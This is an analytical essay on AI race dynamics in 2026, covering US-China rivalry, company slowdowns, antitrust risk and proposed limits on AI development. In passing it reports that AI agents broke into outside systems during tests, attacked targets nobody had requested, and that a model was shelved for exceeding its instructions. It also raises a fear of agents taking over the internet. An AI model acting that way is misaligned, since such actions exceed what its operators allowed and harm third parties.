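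The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* offers a bleaker account of why states might race. It imagines a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. It contrasts this with a normal market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. That contrast is too strong, because companies in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also keep racing when each would prefer that nobody reached AGI.

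### Would a truce between governments calm the companies?

The historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of American companies and the other between two superpowers. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather* and the superpowers to the United States and the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the companies' need to behave like the Mafia.

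Ferguson wants the United States and China to agree on limits and keep the most dangerous models from spreading, as nuclear states did with the bomb. The Soviet Union was unwilling to discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up. But Ferguson thinks China should want to negotiate now, because it is behind and must fear an American attack on its computer systems. He also thinks that fear might lead China to try to seize Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

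He barely explains how a truce would restrain the companies. His own analogy suggests that it might not, because arms control stabilised the nuclear race, but criminal trials broke the Mafia's leadership in the 1980s. He also proposes a separate remedy for the companies, a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, which would hardly be necessary if peace with China were enough.

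Ferguson could still be right if, as in Polborn's model, the competitor that most wants to win determines how reckless all the others are. If that competitor is a government, making it less eager to win would let companies be more careful too, but if it is a company chasing customers or AGI, a truce between governments would not reduce the pressure. Google's response to ChatGPT fits the second possibility better.

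A truce could still help by making it harder for American politicians to reject a safety law on the ground that it would hand victory to China. Companies would then have to oppose the law on its merits. Ferguson's remedy therefore looks more promising for restoring limits on unsafe technology than for reducing the pressure to deploy it.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely objects that the commission had only thin evidence that China was racing, and cites an observer who found it telling that the commission had not asked for an Apollo project. However, the commission wanted Congress to give leading AI and data-centre companies long contracts and funding, not to set up a secret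 government laboratory.

American AI is organised very differently from either of the earlier programmes:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | American AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | The government | Mostly investors, customers and large technology companies |
| Who decides on use or release | The president and the war department | NASA | Each company |
| Main customer | The armed forces | The government | Businesses and the public |
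| End point | A usable bomb | A landing by the end of 1969 | None that everyone accepts |

AI development in the United States is funded and controlled very differently from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Four companies planned to spend more in 2026 than either programme cost in total, after adjusting for inflation, and they expect customers to pay for it. Nobody in the American government controls AI companies as the president controlled the Manhattan Project or the head of NASA controlled Apollo.

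The rush also has no obvious end. NASA slowed down once it had landed on the Moon, but the Soviet Union answered the first atomic bombs with a crash programme. AI looks more like the bomb. Arbel and Tokson say AI has no finish line, and Anthropic agrees that "race" is misleading for that reason. The main exception would be an AI that improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because progress usually gets harder and would still depend on chips and electricity.

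The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest the United States has come to a national AI programme. In his order, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to use AI for scientific research by connecting the energy department's supercomputers and data with models, many from private companies. It does not put the government in charge of building AGI or of deciding when a company may release a model.

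A real state programme might make it easier to stop. In the role-playing games described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players usually cooperated only after a government had taken over the companies or formed partnerships with them. But the same government would then build the system, use it and decide whether it was safe. The Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak shows how badly that can go when the government keeps its work secret from citizens.

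Such a programme might also frighten China into attacking. In a March 2025 paper described in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that an American bid to control superintelligence could provoke a Chinese cyberattack. Two months earlier, Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could make a state quick to strike in a crisis.

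Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give a country overwhelming military power. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival would have reason to go to war to prevent it. A system strong enough to overpower another great power may also be too strong for its makers to control. If they did control it, a few people would hold enough power to endanger the democracy they had set out to defend.

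They conclude that the two governments face a problem of trust, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 3q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing, so holding back is better when q is above one half.

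The result depends on the assumption that winning alone is worse than a shared halt. If a government values winning alone at 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than 3q, so the government will race however much it trusts the other. Aschenbrenner would probably choose numbers closer to these. But if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers of winning, the governments can stop without liking each other or changing their goals, as long as each can check that the other has stopped.

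## Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the two leading American AI companies delayed some of their own work and asked for rules that would slow everyone else's too. These attempts are useful evidence because a company that tries to slow down usually has to explain why it can't slow down further.

### From the July letter to the November statements

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI developers signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

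Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

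Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on 12 September for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
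2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and that Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI as well.

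Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September news broke that the company was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour. The next day President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

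On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

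A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI, but this doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The newsletter adds that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month.

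Investors may also have been calm because the delay did not withdraw any product from sale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before the listing. The delayed model would not have earned anything for months anyway.

The delay could still be expensive later. Anthropic sells about $7.8 billion of services every six weeks at its third-quarter rate. If the delay eventually let competitors take 5 per cent of those sales (an invented figure), the company would lose about $390 million. It would lose far more if customers left permanently.

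When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up revenue that could have started within weeks. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that commercial pressure has limits. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, and customers liked it, so the company could wait. It also had commercial reasons for caution, because releasing a model that it knew had exceeded instructions, soon after its agents had attacked another company, would have risked lawsuits and the loss of business customers.

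Anthropic had accepted a longer delay that spring, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later estimated, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was the longest of these, at about four months, and shows that a company will accept more than six weeks. In September, however, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is only 6 to 12 per cent of that time.

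### Whether rivals can believe it

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's slowdown can slow the others only if they believe it is real. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the training run's original date or will see when it begins. It still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

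OpenAI has the same difficulty with its competitors. Altman and Brockman write that the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They give no figure, and a company has an obvious reason to say that its own caution put it at a disadvantage.

Evaluators inside the companies could help. The testing nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, measuring how fast its models were improving. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition between the companies therefore makes it harder to check their work, even though it is also why checks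 are needed.

OpenAI's other suggestion is a common measure of progress called perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/16 has a perplexity of 16, as if it were picking at random among 16 words. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, even though they could help its competitors.

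Comparing these figures between companies is difficult. Suppose another company's model splits every word into two pieces and gives each piece a probability of 1/4. It predicts whole words as well as the first model, since 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but its perplexity per piece is only 4. Companies could correct for this by agreeing on a unit and a test text. A harder problem is that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges this limitation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them with internal code.

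The proposal leaves out much that a binding limit would need. Diario TI notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that don't.

### Competition law

It may be illegal for competitors to agree to slow down together, though each company may slow down on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

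The companies started talking without a waiver. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, recounts that two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide and ask for an injunction and triple damages. Their evidence is almost entirely public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they might be breaking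 the law.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. He seems to agree with Amodei about the danger but not about who should deal with it.

American courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who say that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

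The AI companies have a better case than the engineers in one respect, because the engineers had a written rule. The executives who supported Amodei endorsed a general aim in public but did not name a speed or a date. The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and a shared opinion is not necessarily one. Altman's firmest promise, to admit evaluators, does not by itself limit what OpenAI produces. The companies may find the weeks of private talks harder to explain, depending on what they discussed.

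No ruling had appeared by early December. The damages might be too small to deter companies of this size. If ten million subscribers had each lost $1 of value a month for six months (again, invented numbers), they could claim $60 million, or $180 million after tripling. An injunction would matter more, because it could stop the companies from discussing a slowdown at all.

Anthropic's November delay avoids most of this legal risk because the company acted alone, and a binding law would avoid it too. The White House accord gives weaker protection because it is voluntary, so a company that slowed down could not claim that the government had ordered it to.

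### The China argument in Washington

Trump rejected the slowdown soon after Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He signed the accord three days later. He was evidently willing to support voluntary checks inside the companies but not a limit on how fast they developed AI.

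Amodei uses a version of the same argument. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he doesn't think this rules out a slower pace. As Mowshowitz summarises the November essay, America has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz thinks the advantage is even larger. He also complains that Amodei never says whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If he wouldn't, China isn't his main reason for opposing one.

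ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines how much of its lead over China the US would lose by slowing down. On average, Chinese models have appeared about seven months after comparable American ones. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up about half of that gap by distillation, training their models on the output of American ones.

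These figures allow a rough calculation. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 13/4 months, or a little over three. If American companies stopped using half of their computing power to improve their models, they would lose one doubling. If distillation still saved Chinese companies 6.5 months, America's lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about 3.3, a serious loss that would still leave it ahead.

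Delaying the release of finished models might not help China catch up. If American companies waited six months longer before releasing each model, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

The arithmetic makes this conclusion look more certain than it is. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. If so, delaying a release would hold Chinese companies back less than ChinaTalk assumes, although the defences themselves would also widen the American lead. Delaying release also does little about the self-improvement that worries Amodei, because companies could still use the models internally.

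### China's answer

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It does not oblige either country to build AI more slowly, so it falls well short of the truce Ferguson hopes for.

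Chinese companies showed little interest in slowing down. They released 16 models in one month that autumn, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer told Nikkei that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His objection was as much commercial as national, since DeepSeek attracts users by letting them download its models and run them on their own computers.

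On 2 December, several Chinese experts rejected the American proposals at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than a few chief executives.

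Their disagreement with Amodei is narrower than it sounds. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are similar to those Amodei wants to slow down. Gong would not limit how fast companies develop AI, but he wants to regulate it like civil aviation, which requires certification before use. This could slow deployment more than any restriction American AI companies now face. The panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

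None of these experts was negotiating for the Chinese government. Faisal writes that its foreign ministry had dismissed the September proposals as fearmongering meant to preserve American supremacy.

The ministry could cite Amodei's September essay in support of this charge. The essay also called for tighter restrictions on China, which he wrote could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, who finds it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the objection is reasonable, because a government is less likely to accept a common limit if the other side plans to use the next few years to get further ahead.

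Amodei's plan therefore openly includes containing China, but that goal can't explain the delays. A company that wanted only to stay ahead of China would restrict Chinese access to chips and keep training its own models at full speed. Anthropic instead gave up six weeks that its Chinese competitors could use.

### Marketing and smaller competitors

Tech Trenches accuses Anthropic of using warnings as advertising, since each one this year came close to a product launch or a financial event. The newsletter admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. The timing is weak evidence because AI companies launch products so often. If a company had 12 evenly spaced launches or financial events a year, every day would fall within about 15 days of one.

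A delay can also be both real and good publicity. If customers and investors reward a company for announcing a delay, it loses less by slowing down. But this would favour delays that are easy to announce and require little sacrifice, and Anthropic's November delay fits that description better than OpenAI's decision to shelve a product.

Amodei's proposed rules might benefit Anthropic in another way. He wants a law requiring risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside each company, limits on AI that builds its own successor, and the power to block models that become too capable for their safeguards. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would not face it until it was about to catch up. If compliance cost $100 million a year, for example, Anthropic would spend about 0.12% of the $81 billion it raised in November, while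 a competitor with $1 billion would spend 10% of its money.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of trying to capture its regulators by spreading fear. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, according to UA.News. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is happening openly, and much of the public distrusts the industry.

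A draft bill that leaked in October complicates the accusation that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hurt small competitors. Anthropic had been promoting the bill in Congress, and it was weaker than the law Amodei described six weeks later. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only to prevent imminent, large-scale harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic then promised to revise that part, and Amodei now says that states should be free to go further. A company trying to hurt small competitors through regulation would be unlikely to start with such a light bill. The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted fewer rules for itself than its public statements suggest.

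### Delays with and without anyone's consent

| Step | Length | Whose consent it needed | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About four months | Nobody else's | Done |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training in August | Two weeks | Nobody else's | Done |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Nobody else's | Done |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Nobody else's | Under way |
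| Companies limit how far AI exceeds people | Open-ended | Competitors' | Proposed |
| All frontier companies wait before using a much stronger model to build its successor | 60 to 90 days | Congress's | Proposed |

The companies carried out or began every delay they could impose on themselves, even though they had no promise from China and no binding agreement with their competitors. So neither market competition nor state rivalry makes slowing down impossible. The other delays are still proposals, but that is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears, because a company can change its plans in a day, while Congress rarely passes a major law in a few months.

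Under Anthropic's own version of the last proposal, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If a new model doubles the speed of research, a company loses half a day of its lead for each day it waits to use the model. Anthropic would lose a week by waiting 14 days, and 30 to 45 days by waiting 60 to 90 days. That is a lot to give up alone when the next American company is seldom more than a few months behind.

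If the law made every American frontier company wait, none would lose ground to another. They would still lose 30 to 45 days to any Chinese company that did not wait, or between 8 and 25 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The gap between the wait that Anthropic accepts and the wait that it asks for is what one would expect if American competitors were the main reason it does not wait longer. (It may also just be starting cautiously, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the company may extend them.)

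The argument about China matters more to whether the law passes than competition between companies does. Trump does not need to worry about whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, and he opposed a slowdown by talking about who would win. His position leaves each company to decide how long it can wait while its American competitors keep working.
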